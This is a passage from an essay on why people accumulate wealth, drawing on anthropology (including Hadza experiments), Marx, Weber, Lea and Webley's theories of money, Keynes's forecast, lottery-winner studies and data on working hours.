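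### What parents can pass on

A fortune can outgrow a single life if parents can leave it to their children. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*, measured how strongly wealth passes between generations in 21 populations. They counted land, cattle and other goods as material wealth, strength and skill as embodied wealth, and allies or food-sharing partners as relational wealth. In their model, a household's wealth, measured in logarithms, is

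β × (parents' wealth) + (1 − β) × (average wealth) + luck

If β is 0, the parents' wealth makes no difference to the child's. A child whose parents had twice the average wealth can expect about 14 per cent more than the average when β is 0.19, and 35 per cent more when it is 0.43.

| Way of living | β for all wealth | β for material wealth | Importance of material wealth | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
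| Foraging | 0.19 | 0.17 | 15% | 0.25 |
| Horticulture | 0.18 | 0.09 | 21% | 0.27 |
| Herding | 0.43 | 0.67 | 61% | 0.42 |
| Farming | 0.36 | 0.55 | 59% | 0.48 |

Among foragers and horticulturalists (people who grow crops, usually without ploughs and with little or no market in land), a child from the richest tenth of families is more than three times as likely to end up in the richest tenth as a child from the poorest tenth. The ratio is about 11 among farmers and more than 20 among herders.

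Where β is high, children inherit more of the gains from their parents' good luck. In the model, the long-run variance of wealth equals the variance of luck divided by 1 − β². For material wealth, that is about 1.03 times the variance of luck among foragers and 1.8 times among herders. *Inheritance and inequality among nomads of South Siberia* points out that herds also breed, so owners of large herds can get richer faster than owners of small ones. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* argues that a successful household with its own store of grain no longer needs to share with its neighbours as insurance against bad times.

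Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues attribute 45 per cent of the difference in β to technology, because herders and farmers depend more on material wealth. They attribute the other 55 per cent to institutions, because a given kind of wealth passes more strongly to children in some societies than in others. But some of that 55 per cent may have other causes, since cattle might pass to heirs more reliably than household utensils under any set of customs. *The economics of early inequality* also notes that the estimates of how important each kind of wealth is rest on ethnographers' opinions, although Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues got similar results using statistical estimates.

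Growing crops does not seem to be enough to make people unequal, since horticulturalists are about as equal as foragers. Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, compared house sizes within ancient settlements. They found no robust rise in inequality in the 2,000 years after crops became common, or after herds or draught animals did. House size is a rough guide to wealth, and some regions have few data. Still, the result fits their view that a surplus makes inequality possible, but whether inequality follows depends on what people do and how they govern themselves.

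### Attachment to biscuits and lighters

These figures describe what people own, and a herder with a hundred cattle may want no more than a forager does. Apicella and colleagues came closer to studying wants by testing 91 Hadza adults for the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. The experimenter gave each person one of two similar packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and offered to exchange it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. People whose choice isn't affected by ownership should swap about half the time.

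In remote camps, people swapped 53 per cent of the time. In camps near the village of Mangola, where Hadza sell bows to tourists and buy food and alcohol, they swapped only 25 per cent of the time. The more possessive people are unlikely to have simply moved towards the village. Only 3.8 per cent of social ties linked camps on opposite sides of the lake, which suggests that few people had migrated.

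The Hadza near Mangola had also encountered new goods, paid work and foreigners, so Apicella and colleagues cannot conclude that markets caused the difference. Nor does attachment to possessions steadily increase with trade, since an earlier study found no endowment effect among experienced sports card traders. Someone who prefers to keep her own biscuits may also not want a second packet. The Hadza experiment does suggest that people who share a language and ancestry can treat their possessions differently because their surroundings differ.

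### Money advanced to obtain more money

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx contrasts two ways of using money. A weaver sells cloth and uses the money to buy bread. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity, and the weaver has what she wanted once she gets the bread. A capitalist starts with money, buys goods, and sells them for more money. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is larger than M. A man who turns £100 into £110 ends with the same kind of thing he started with, so his only reason for the exchange is to have more of it, and he has just as much reason to invest the £110 in the same way.

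Marx refers to Aristotle here, but the capitalist Marx describes need not have confused money with wealth. He could spend his £10 profit on dinner each time, and his capital would never grow. Marx argues that competition makes this dangerous. Rivals keep enlarging and improving their factories, so a capitalist has to expand his capital just to preserve it. This resembles Hobbes's argument about the moderate man, except that the threat is bankruptcy rather than invasion.

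Max Weber asked how people came to feel that they ought to keep accumulating wealth. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), he argued that people naturally want to earn enough to live as they are accustomed to, not to earn more and more. He described a farm worker who mowed 2½ acres a day at 1 mark an acre. When the rate rose to 1.25 marks, the man mowed only 2 acres a day, which earned him the same 2½ marks as before.

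Weber traced the change partly to religion. Luther taught that ordinary work was a calling, a task set by God. Calvinists added that God had already chosen whom to save and that nobody could alter the choice. Anxious believers looked for signs that they were among the saved, and came to see steady success at work as such a sign. Their religion also condemned luxury, so they worked hard, spent little and built up capital. Weber thought that this belief had largely faded by his own time, but that the economic system now forced people to work as if they had a calling.

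Large fortunes don't require this belief. Weber noted that Florence was a great financial centre in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, when moralists there thought making profits was at best tolerable. He also thought greed was found in every age. The new idea, in his view, was that a person has a duty to keep earning.

The economist Armen Alchian showed how competition could produce profitable firms whatever their managers wanted. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he imagines thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so the cars on the other roads soon run out of fuel. An observer might praise the drivers who are still moving for their foresight. Similarly, managers may aim at profit, fame or a quiet life, but firms that keep losing money close. The survivors will mostly be profitable, even if some are just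 lucky.

Alchian's firms need to make some profit, but they don't have to grow. Growth could come from differences in what owners want. Suppose 50 of 100 equally sized companies pay out all their profits and stay the same size, while the other 50 reinvest theirs and grow by 8 per cent a year. After thirty years, the second group holds about 91 per cent of the capital. The owners still want what they wanted at the start, but someone who looked only at the largest companies would think that nearly all owners want to expand.

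After the sale, no rival could ruin the founder, so competition can't explain why she went back to work. But it may help to explain why she seems typical, because founders who sell their companies and retire rarely appear in the business press.

### Rulers, raiders and rules against keeping

People sought great wealth long before capitalism. According to Plutarch, the Roman politician Crassus began with 300 talents and had 7,100 before his last war, partly because he bought burning houses cheaply. Viking crews crossed the North Sea to rob monasteries. Some foragers accumulated wealth too. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* cites archaeological evidence of slavery on the Pacific Northwest coast. In some foraging societies, families defended rich fishing sites and passed them on.

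Institutions could also explain accumulation in Rome, which rewarded it because a rich man could pay for allies and soldiers. But the more kinds of society this explanation covers, the less it has to do with capitalism. If chiefs, raiders, politicians and bankers all accumulate when they get the chance, they may share an inclination to do so.

Evidence from the distant past doesn't settle how much early humans wanted to accumulate. Archaeologists have found few signs of lasting inequality from before about 11,000 years ago, according to *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality*, though some dispute this. *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) criticizes the assumption that early humans must have been egalitarian because many modern foragers are. If early humans were equal, they may have wanted little, or their companions may have kept them from getting more.

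The customs that keep foragers equal suggest that some of them want more. People would have little need for a custom of asking for someone's second knife if nobody wanted a second one, and the person who asks wants a knife too. Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, asked 117 Hadza adults, privately and away from camp, to divide banana chips between themselves and an unnamed campmate. When people started with more than the campmate, only 40.9 per cent gave any away, as Eurasia Review's *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers* reports. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, also emphasize foragers' concern for their own status, resources and independence when they explain how these societies stay fairly equal.

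A person who is often hungry can keep a few extra banana chips without wanting unlimited wealth. One ambitious hunter might also be enough to make a camp insist on sharing, even if everyone else were content with what they had.

A more modest version of the institutional view fits these cases better. People in every society may be inclined to get things and keep them, while institutions determine how much they accumulate and which people do so. An ambitious Hadza hunter eats little more than his neighbours. The same man might have led an army in Rome, or might issue shares in the founder's country. Weber's mower would have seemed sensible in his village but would soon lose his job on a trading floor.

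If people accumulate because their society rewards it, their behavior should change when the rewards do, even within a generation. Something like this has happened among the Hadza near Mangola. In 1995 about one car of tourists came each week in the high season, and by 2010 there were between 10 and 20. The Hadza there now make more bows and arrows than they need, to sell the rest. Much of what they earn seems to go on food, drink and other goods, so they are still selling in order to buy things, which Marx distinguished from using money to make more money.

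## Whether money is wanted only for what it buys

The Hadza who sell bows to tourists soon spend most of what they earn, so they seem to want money for what it buys. This is harder to say of the founder, who goes back to work even though she has more money than she will ever spend. If she wants money only for what it buys, she should lose interest in it once it stops being useful to her.

Money can stop being useful in two ways. It can become worthless, so that nobody can buy anything with it, as has happened in whole countries. Or its owner can run out of things to do with it even though it keeps its value, a situation psychologists have imitated in the laboratory using chocolate.

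### Why the desire for money puzzles biologists

Lea and Webley point out that natural selection easily explains most strong human motives. Hunger, for example, leads people to food, which they need to survive, and other animals get hungry too. But coins do nothing for the body, and no other species has a motive much like the desire for money.

Selection has probably not had time to produce such a motive either, since people have used money for only about 120 generations. The short time alone may not rule it out, since the ability to digest milk as an adult also evolved recently. But people from societies without money soon learn to use it when they move to one that has it. If the desire depended on genes that had spread since the invention of money, these newcomers should lack it. Lea and Webley conclude that there is no "money instinct" and that money must get its appeal from older motives.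 They think the only alternative is that the desire comes entirely from culture.

### A tool or a drug

According to what Lea and Webley call Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things they want, just as they want a screwdriver only for what they can do with it. The theory is broad, since people can use money to get status or security as well as food. It covers, for example, a founder who earns money to impress her rivals.

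Lea and Webley's alternative, Drug Theory, starts from chemicals such as morphine. Morphine acts on brain receptors that evolved to respond to substances the body makes, but nobody thinks that taking it helped our ancestors have more children. They extend the idea to anything that triggers an evolved response without providing the benefit for which the response evolved. Saccharin, for example, tastes sweet but provides no calories. Early researchers on animal behavior found many other examples. Male grayling butterflies court cardboard discs, herring gull chicks beg for food from a striped knitting needle, and greylag geese try to hatch Easter eggs.

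Readers respond to pornographic writing only because they understand the words, since print looks nothing like a body. Lea and Webley think money also works through understanding, and they call it a "cognitive drug". Their theory requires only that money sometimes attracts people without serving any biological function. It doesn't require addiction or ruin, though the name suggests both.

Lea and Webley count Skinner's and Allport's accounts as versions of Drug Theory, along with Freud's idea that children transfer an early interest in faeces to coins. So if Tool Theory were inadequate, we would still have to find out whether the liking that money satisfies is innate or acquired.

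### When a currency dies

People quickly lose interest in a currency that no longer buys anything. In a 2006 commentary on Lea and Webley's article, Romanowich, Fantino and Stolarz-Fantino reproduce a photograph of a German woman in 1923 using a pile of banknotes as kindling. When the rouble collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, many Russian businesses returned to barter. In Central Europe, where people could more easily get dollars and Deutschmarks, they used those instead.

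Lea and Webley accept that this supports Tool Theory, but they see two signs that people also want money for more than what it buys. The first is that people in countries with decades of high inflation stop wanting the local currency but remain keen on dollars, so their confidence in money in general survives. This is weak evidence, because dollars still buy things. The second is that some people keep old coins and foreign notes they can't use. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotal, and the attachment seems slight, since people who keep these coins and notes would not work overtime to get more.

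Experiments have also found that people keep trading money while it loses value. Ascoli and McCabe, in *Scarcity begets addiction*, think this fits the idea of money as a drug, though they add that the exchanges money makes possible remain valuable. It can also be sensible to accept a declining currency if you expect to pass it on before it becomes worthless.

People who kept working for money after it had become useless to them might still not want it for its own sake. Kemp and Grace, in *Operant contingencies and "near-money"*, compare such people with dogs that learned to jump over a hurdle to avoid an electric shock. The dogs went on jumping long after the experimenters had turned off the shocks, because a dog that always jumps never finds out that it no longer needs to. Similarly, a man who works long hours because he fears poverty may never discover that he could stop. He still wants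 money as a means, but he is wrong about how much he needs.

This could explain some people who never stop working, but it doesn't fit the founder well, because she stopped for eighteen months and didn't become poor.

### Coins, gifts and air miles

Most of Lea and Webley's evidence concerns money that can still be spent. They argue that people often value it in ways that don't match what it can buy. In a 1947 experiment, for example, children overestimated the size of coins compared with similar objects. British adults later remembered coins from before the 1971 currency reform as larger than the identical coins under their new names, after inflation had greatly reduced their value. These findings suggest that value affects perception, but a very useful tool might also look larger, so they don't show that anyone wanted a coin for more than it would buy.

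People suffer from money illusion when they respond to a sum of money rather than to what it will buy. Suppose a woman's pay rises by 2 per cent in a year when prices rise by 5 per cent. She can buy about 3 per cent less, but she may still be pleased with her raise. Economists have found money illusion in experiments and surveys, and among investors and small firms. Lea and Webley argue that even a partial separation between the desire for money and its usefulness counts against a pure Tool Theory. However, the woman may want money only for what it buys and be bad at adjusting for inflation. If she felt less pleased as soon as someone explained the calculation, she probably did not want the larger number for itself.

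Gifts raise a different problem for Tool Theory, which implies that cash should be the best present because the recipient can buy whatever she likes with it. But Lea and Webley found that young adults in Britain thought it wrong to give money to their mothers. People often find a book token much more acceptable, although it buys only books. In Ghana, by contrast, giving money can be a sign of respect. Lea and Webley conclude that money affects people in ways that they sometimes want to avoid. The reluctance to give cash is good evidence that people don't treat money as a neutral tool, but it shows them refusing to use money rather than wanting more of it. Booth's simpler explanation is that cash suggests the giver hasn't thought about what this particular person would like.

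Markman and colleagues describe an experiment on whether people keep the uses of money in mind. They approached German students who smoked, just after a long lecture where they couldn't smoke. Half had to stay in the classroom, while the others went outside and smoked. All could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs each. Some could win three cartons of cigarettes, and others about the same value in cash. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could satisfy a present craving.

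The students who needed a cigarette were slightly more likely than the others to buy tickets for cigarettes. But they rarely bought tickets for cash, while students who had just smoked did so fairly often. Markman and colleagues argue that if the students had thought of money as a tool, a craving for cigarettes would not have made cash less attractive, since cash buys cigarettes. The result suggests that people with an urgent want can overlook what money could do for them. But the desire for money fell here while its usefulness stayed the same. To explain the founder, we need evidence that the desire can persist when the usefulness falls.

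Kemp and Grace looked for such evidence in air miles, which resemble money but buy much less. If part of money's appeal has nothing to do with its uses, people should overvalue air miles. In a British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth between £7 and £12. In New Zealand, people would pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points, which bought travel worth about NZ$12.50 at cheap-ticket prices. People outside the scheme offered a median of only NZ$20.

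Kemp and Grace say nobody had yet tested the idea rigorously. Few people know what an air mile is worth, so the respondents may simply have guessed too high. The evidence would be more convincing if people still overpaid just after reading the exact exchange rate.

### What money might be imitating

Drug Theory is weak unless we can say which natural reward money resembles. Lea and Webley suggest trade and play. Among unrelated people who live together for years, someone who helps another can expect help later, which biologists call reciprocal altruism. Selection could have favored people who enjoyed such exchanges, because they built wider networks of people they could rely on. Money may then give people the pleasure of trading even when a trade brings them no real advantage. This would also explain why cash is awkward between close relatives, who don't normally insist on being repaid.

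Children also like to carry small objects around and swap them. Lea and Webley think coins appeal to this liking, and they predict that people will manage money less well as it becomes more abstract. They mention reports of people who can't control their spending with each new form of money. But the founder still wants more money even though her wealth is mostly figures on a screen, so the desire to handle objects can't explain much of her motivation. It might help explain why people first took to coins.

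A love of exchange is also a doubtful explanation for why people keep wealth. Dewitte points out that saving withdraws money from exchange, so someone who loved exchange should want to spend it. He adds that people who disliked unsettled accounts should avoid debt, yet credit cards are far more popular than prepaid ones. He suggests that money appeals to a desire for independence, since the rich, unlike the poor, do not have to sell their labor in hard times. People might therefore value money even when they have no plans to spend it.

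Booth and Bouissac both propose hoarding as an explanation. Many animals store far more food than they need, and laboratory rats even hoard blocks of wood. Bouissac cites a study of patients who compulsively collected things and had damage to part of the frontal lobes. He suggests that people have a drive to collect, which the damaged part normally restrains. This is some evidence that people can want to accumulate things regardless of their use. But most people who accumulate money have healthy brains, and a desire to keep things does not explain why the founder risks her savings on a new company.

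Ascoli and McCabe think scarcity matters more than any particular instinct. Food and opportunities for exchange were valuable and hard to get for most of human history. Since nobody could count on finding them later, selection may have favored people who took as much as they could whenever they had the chance. They cite studies in which rats lived about 30 per cent longer on about 60 per cent of the food they would choose to eat. They think people with unlimited food may similarly eat out of something like addiction rather than for biological advantage.

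The comparison with rats is less helpful than it looks, because selection favors having more offspring, and a rat that lives longer may not have more. Food in general, like sweetness, is an awkward model for a desire without limit, because even people who overeat stop after a large meal.

Ainslie's explanation doesn't need a separate instinct. He argues that pleasant feelings fade if people can have them whenever they like, so people attach them to events that are rare and hard to bring about, such as a victory in sport. Money makes a good prize because many people compete for it, and they compete for it because it is useful. But winning it brings a pleasure distinct from that of spending it. Several of his acquaintances, for example, admitted to being tempted to drive so far for cheaper petrol that they would lose money on the trip.

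On this account, income should lose its appeal as a prize once it becomes predictable, even though it still buys as much. This fits the founder fairly well, since the interest on her $50 million arrives every month whatever she does, while a new company may fail.

Lea and Webley say in *Money* (2006), their reply to the commentaries, that they still prefer trade and play but accept that other instincts may be involved. They also defend the theory as testable. Ross and Spurrett had complained that almost everything people enjoy, including food and sex, is partly a tool and partly a drug, so the distinction excludes nothing. They also objected, more specifically, that people who hoard money purely to have it, rather than for status or security, are extremely rare. Ross and Spurrett give no figures for this, but Lea and Webley's article gives none to the contrary.

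### More chocolate than anyone could eat

Money can also lose its usefulness when its owner has enough. This is hard to study in real life, because someone who seems to have enough may be saving for her heirs or for an emergency. *Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) ruled out such reasons in the laboratory, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes how.

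Participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. "High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 presses, while "low earners" had to press 120 times for each one. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any chocolate away. So they had no reason to earn more than they could eat there.

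High earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3, wasting about 60 per cent. According to HuffPost, they had predicted they would eat 3.75, so they had not badly misjudged their appetites. Caution about being hungrier than expected might explain one or two extra chocolates, but hardly six. Low earners earned only 2.5 on average, less than they expected to eat.

Hsee and colleagues call this "mindless accumulation". They think people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough. If so, people should do about the same amount of work whatever they earn for it, which is what Hsee and colleagues report. The averages imply about 215 presses by high earners and 300 by low earners. This gap is much smaller than we would expect if both groups had been aiming for the same number of chocolates. Four chocolates, for example, would have taken a high earner 80 presses and a low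 earner 480.

Volunteers may also have done a similar amount of work simply because pressing a button seemed to be the point of the experiment. A second study slightly weakens this objection. Participants earned jokes, all of which then appeared on a screen within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to read them. The best number was 6.6 on average, which allowed about 27 seconds for each joke. People who started work at once earned 11.3, which left about 16 seconds for each. People who first had to think about how many they wanted earned 6.9 and reported being happier at the end.

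The prompt may have worked partly by hinting that the researchers expected moderation. But if Hsee and colleagues are right about why it worked, the participants wanted the chocolates or jokes only to enjoy them, and kept working because they didn't stop to ask whether they had enough. Someone who wanted a pile of chocolates or jokes for its own sake would have no reason to stop earning more when asked how many she could use. Working without asking whether one has enough would rarely have caused trouble when most people had to work all day to meet their needs.

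Hsee says only that the results may apply to real life, and hopes that others will run field studies. Pressing a button for a few minutes is very different from pursuing a career. If the founder is accumulating mindlessly, she is doing so despite having had eighteen months without work to think about how much she wants.

### Money in the brain

In a 2004 brain-scan study that Lea and Webley cite, immediate payments activated parts of the brain associated with immediate reward. The payments were vouchers for an online bookshop, so participants had to wait days for anything they bought. Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, it should not have this effect, because its benefits come later.

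But the brain also responds immediately to signs of later rewards. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning about rewards, become active when an animal notices a signal that food is coming, much as they do when it arrives. Kemp and Grace therefore doubt that the tool and drug accounts are easy to separate. A voucher could excite someone at once because she has learned what it can buy.

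Mouras reviews studies that compared money with other rewards. In a 2001 study, the prospect of winning money in a game of chance activated some of the same brain areas as cocaine did in addicts. In another, with only eight volunteers, the nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to larger potential gains. Ascoli and McCabe report that skipping a meal or two makes the brain respond in a similar way to food, which people need, so the overlap with cocaine doesn't show that money acts like a drug. It might mean only that the brain compares very different rewards on a common scale. The participants could also spend what they won, so these scans can't show how they would respond to money without a use. Scanning people as they win money they know they can never spend would be more informative.

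### How much of the desire survives

People lose almost all desire for a particular currency once it no longer buys anything. This is strong evidence that they want banknotes as a means, and against any theory that they become deeply attached to the notes themselves. Air miles and money illusion suggest that people value money somewhat inaccurately, which is different from wanting it for its own sake.

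We can't tell from a currency's collapse whether people want buying power for its own sake, because someone who wanted it that way would abandon worthless marks for dollars as quickly as anyone else. Ainslie's prize-seeker would also give up the marks fairly soon, since they would no longer be much of a prize. So the explanation from acquired ends is consistent with this evidence as long as the acquired end is buying power or winning. An inborn liking for independence is also consistent with it, because worthless marks make nobody independent.

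To separate these explanations from the usefulness of money, researchers would have to study people who could spend more money but are certain they never will. The chocolate experiment comes closest, and it suggests that people may keep earning out of habit and stop when they think about it. If the founder has thought carefully about what another $50 million would do for her, has found no answer, and still gives up her evenings to earn it, neither usefulness nor habit explains her choice well. She may want buying power for itself, or something else that comes with earning money, such as respect or the work.

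## Whether people stop when they have enough

The founder may be unusual. Perhaps most people with $50 million would stop working for money. If so, a theory of endless accumulation has to explain why only a few people carry on. Economists have long wondered about this, and can now compare what people say with what they do when they win a lottery, get a raise or grow old.

### A forecast for 2030

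The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) during a depression. He thought the average person's standard of living had barely changed between 2000 BC and 1700, but that investment and invention had since begun to compound. He forecast that by 2030 people in the advanced countries would live four to eight times as well as in 1930. If humanity avoided major wars and much population growth, he thought it might by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence.

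Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying those needs would lift them above their neighbors. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since people can't all be above their neighbors. But he thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, in the sense that they would prefer to put any further energy into something other than making money. They could still want more goods, as long as they wanted free time more.

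Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week because he thought people would be discontented without some work, not because they would need that many hours to earn a living. He thought countless generations of struggle had bred the habit of working into them, and that three hours a day would be enough for most. He feared that too much leisure might cause a general "nervous breakdown", and he thought most of the rich people of his time had failed to find a good use for theirs. On this view, the founder might go back to work after eighteen months because she had nothing better to do, rather than because she wanted more money.

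Keynes called the love of money as a possession, rather than as a means of enjoying life, "a somewhat disgusting morbidity". He expected people to say so openly once society no longer needed anyone to accumulate capital. He also described how someone could accumulate forever without loving money. In a story he quotes, a professor owes a tailor £2,000 and offers him £4,000 if he will wait another year. The tailor agrees, as he has every year, and the professor expects him to keep agreeing until he dies. The tailor may want money only for what it buys. But if he compares only this year with next year, waiting always looks better, so he never spends the money.

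Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown roughly as Keynes expected, but a full-time job in either country still takes more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. Either people's needs have no limit, or something else keeps them working.

### What people say would be enough

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. Bain and his colleagues asked them to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a prize in an imaginary lottery. The prizes started at $10,000, each ten times the last, and went up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds, so choosing a smaller one didn't improve the chance of winning.

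Someone with unlimited wants should choose $100 billion. Fewer than 25 per cent of people did so overall, and the share ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The United States was an exception. Most Americans wanted about $100 million or more, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

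Young people were more likely than old people to choose the largest prize, although age made less difference in poorer countries. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) adds that people with unlimited wants more often lived in cities and placed more value on success, power and independence. Such people were also more common in countries where people accept inequality and emphasize the group over the individual. Almost 40 per cent of Indonesians chose $100 billion, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of people in Britain. China was an exception, as few people there had unlimited wants.

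These choices were hypothetical, and they are hard to interpret. Someone who chose $10 million could have taken $100 billion and given the rest away, but may have wanted to seem modest, or thought that bodyguards and requests for money would spoil an ideal life. Someone who chose $100 billion may want little of it for themselves. People who chose the top prize were more likely to say that they would use the money to help others, though when they ranked their values they were no more concerned with helping others than other people were. The gaps between the prizes also make the answers imprecise, since someone who wanted $50 million had to choose between $10 million and $100 million.

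People might also want more once they had what they asked for. Very few respondents can have had $10 million already, so their answers show where they expect to stop rather than where they would. Richer respondents did not want much more than poorer ones, which is some evidence against this, but an ordinary survey includes hardly anyone as rich as the founder.

The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people's wants grow as they acquire more. He drew on American surveys conducted between 1975 and 1991, in which people saw a list of ten goods, such as a second car, nice clothes and a vacation home, and said which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people at every income wanted about two more goods than they owned. But when Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed the answers of all 11,865 participants in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, they found that about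 a third had no unfulfilled wants on the list, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

Someone who owns all ten goods may still want others, such as a yacht. When reviewers raised this objection, Bain replied in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that nobody had criticized Easterlin for the short list. That is a fair complaint about the reviewers, but it doesn't show whether people wanted goods that weren't on the list. His other evidence is more useful. The same surveys asked whether people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and only about half wanted either. The share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so the desire for wealth can change within a generation.

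### What people do when they win

Lotteries come close to an experiment on whether people stop when they have enough, because chance decides who gets the money. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players through official records. It compared people who had the same chance of winning a given amount but won different amounts, so any later difference in their earnings was probably due to the prize.

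Winners' annual earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize. For a prize of one million kronor, or about $140,000, this came to 11,000 kronor a year, 5.5 per cent of average earnings. The drop came almost at once and lasted for more than ten years. Earnings fell mainly because winners worked fewer hours, about 1.3 fewer a week for a prize of this size. The share of winners with a job fell by only 2 percentage points per million kronor won, and winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation.

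Americans responded more strongly. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2024) studied 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 in a lottery, comparing winners with people who won in later years. For every $100 they won, winners earned about $2.30 less each year. Their probability of having a job fell by 3.7 percentage points for every $100,000 won.

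These results are evidence against one simple version of the idea that people want money without limit. If an extra dollar were worth as much to a winner after the win as before, she would have no reason to work less. But winners do exchange some of the money for time, as Keynes expected. Most of them keep working, which doesn't show that they are insatiable, because the average American winner had earned about $34,500 a year before winning, so $100,000 would replace less than three years of work.

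How winners used the prize is more revealing. Golosov and colleagues calculated that if winners spread their prizes evenly until age 80, they would have on average about $7,500 more to use each year. They then estimated from tax records that winners were actually drawing on the money at about $8,300 a year. So people saved most of the prize, but apparently to spend it later. Someone who wanted money for its own sake would have a reason to keep it. However, the records cover only the first few years after the win, and some people may become less willing to spend as they get older.

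The figures for very large prizes are hard to interpret. Americans who won between $30,000 and $300,000 reduced their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 they won, while those who won over $1 million reduced them by less than $1. This doesn't show that the biggest winners were keener to keep working, because earnings can't fall below zero. A man who earned $35,000 a year and won $5 million could give up at most 70 cents a year for every $100 he won. Only about 1 per cent of the winners received more than about $2.8 million before tax, so the study provides little evidence about people like the founder's sister, who won $50 million.

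Few winners seem to have used the money as the founder did. Income from self-employment fell in both countries, although several earlier studies had found that windfalls led people to start businesses. Lottery winners may have less interest in business than people who have already built a company.

The lotteries also let us compare what winners do with what people predict they would do. Cesarini and colleagues mention an American survey in which people's answers implied that they would give up 37 cents of earnings for each extra dollar if they won. Real American winners gave up about 50 cents, or 40 cents after tax, for each extra dollar they had to use in a year, whereas the Swedish winners gave up only about 8 cents per dollar over their lifetimes. The three figures do not measure exactly the same thing, but Americans may have predicted their own behavior quite well. The gap between the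 survey and the Swedish results may therefore reflect a difference between Americans and Swedes rather than a tendency to overestimate how readily one would stop.

### What happens when wages double

A raise has two opposing effects on how much people work. It makes them richer, so they can afford more free time, which economists call the income effect. But they also lose more pay for each hour they take off, which gives them a reason to work longer. Economists call this the substitution effect. A lottery prize has only the income effect. If people respond to higher wages by working less, the income effect must be stronger than the substitution effect.

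Higher wages let people work less for the same income, but they also increase the reward for each extra hour of work. Over the long run, the first effect has been slightly stronger. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) report that hours of work have fallen by a little less than half a per cent a year, across countries and through history, which adds up to about half as much work after 150 years. The United States is an exception, as hours there have shown no trend since the Second World War.

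Boppart, Krusell and Olsson, in a 2017 presentation with the same title, write the relation as

hours next year / hours this year = γ^(−ν)

where γ is the factor by which productivity grows in a year, and ν measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If ν were zero, people would work the same hours however productive they became.

Suppose wages grow with productivity at 2 per cent a year, doubling every 35 years, while hours fall by 0.46 per cent a year, halving in 150 years. Then ν is about 0.23, and hours fall by about 15 per cent each time wages double. The table starts from a 48-hour week and compares this pattern with that of Weber's mower, who wanted a fixed income and worked only until he had earned it.

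| Hourly wage | Weekly hours at the historical rate | Weekly hours for someone who wants a fixed income |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48 | 48 |
| Twice as high | 41 | 24 |
| Four times as high | 35 | 12 |
| Eight times as high | 30 | 6 |

If wages rise as much as Keynes expected living standards to rise, and hours keep falling at the historical rate for each doubling of wages, people will work 30 to 35 hours a week. Reaching fifteen hours would take a little more than seven doublings, or about 250 years at 2 per cent growth a year, rather than the 100 years Keynes predicted. He was right that hours would fall, but he expected people to behave more like the mower than they do. When their wages double, they take about 70 per cent of the gain as extra income and 30 per cent as free time.

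Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2018), in *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, found that adults in poor countries work substantially more hours on average than adults in rich ones. This was true for men and women, and at every age and level of education. Richer countries also have higher taxes, which could discourage work, but in *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* Bick and colleagues conclude from a model that taxes matter less than the income effect, the tendency of people to work less as their income rises.

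In most countries, workers with higher wages work fewer hours, but Bick and colleagues found that in the richest countries they work about as much as workers with lower wages, or more. A surgeon may work longer than a cleaner because she loses more pay for each hour off, because her work is more interesting, or because her colleagues would think less of her if she left early. People who like work or need it less for money may also have sought the training for well-paid jobs. So we can't conclude from these hours that surgeons want wealth for its own sake.

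Working hours can't show directly whether anyone wants wealth itself, because people spend most of what they earn. A family that works 41 hours instead of 24 to pay for a bigger house and a holiday wants the house and the holiday. Keynes may have underestimated how many things people would think of buying, or how much they would want what their neighbors had. To find out whether anyone wants wealth itself, we have to look at people who don't spend it.

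### The rich and the old

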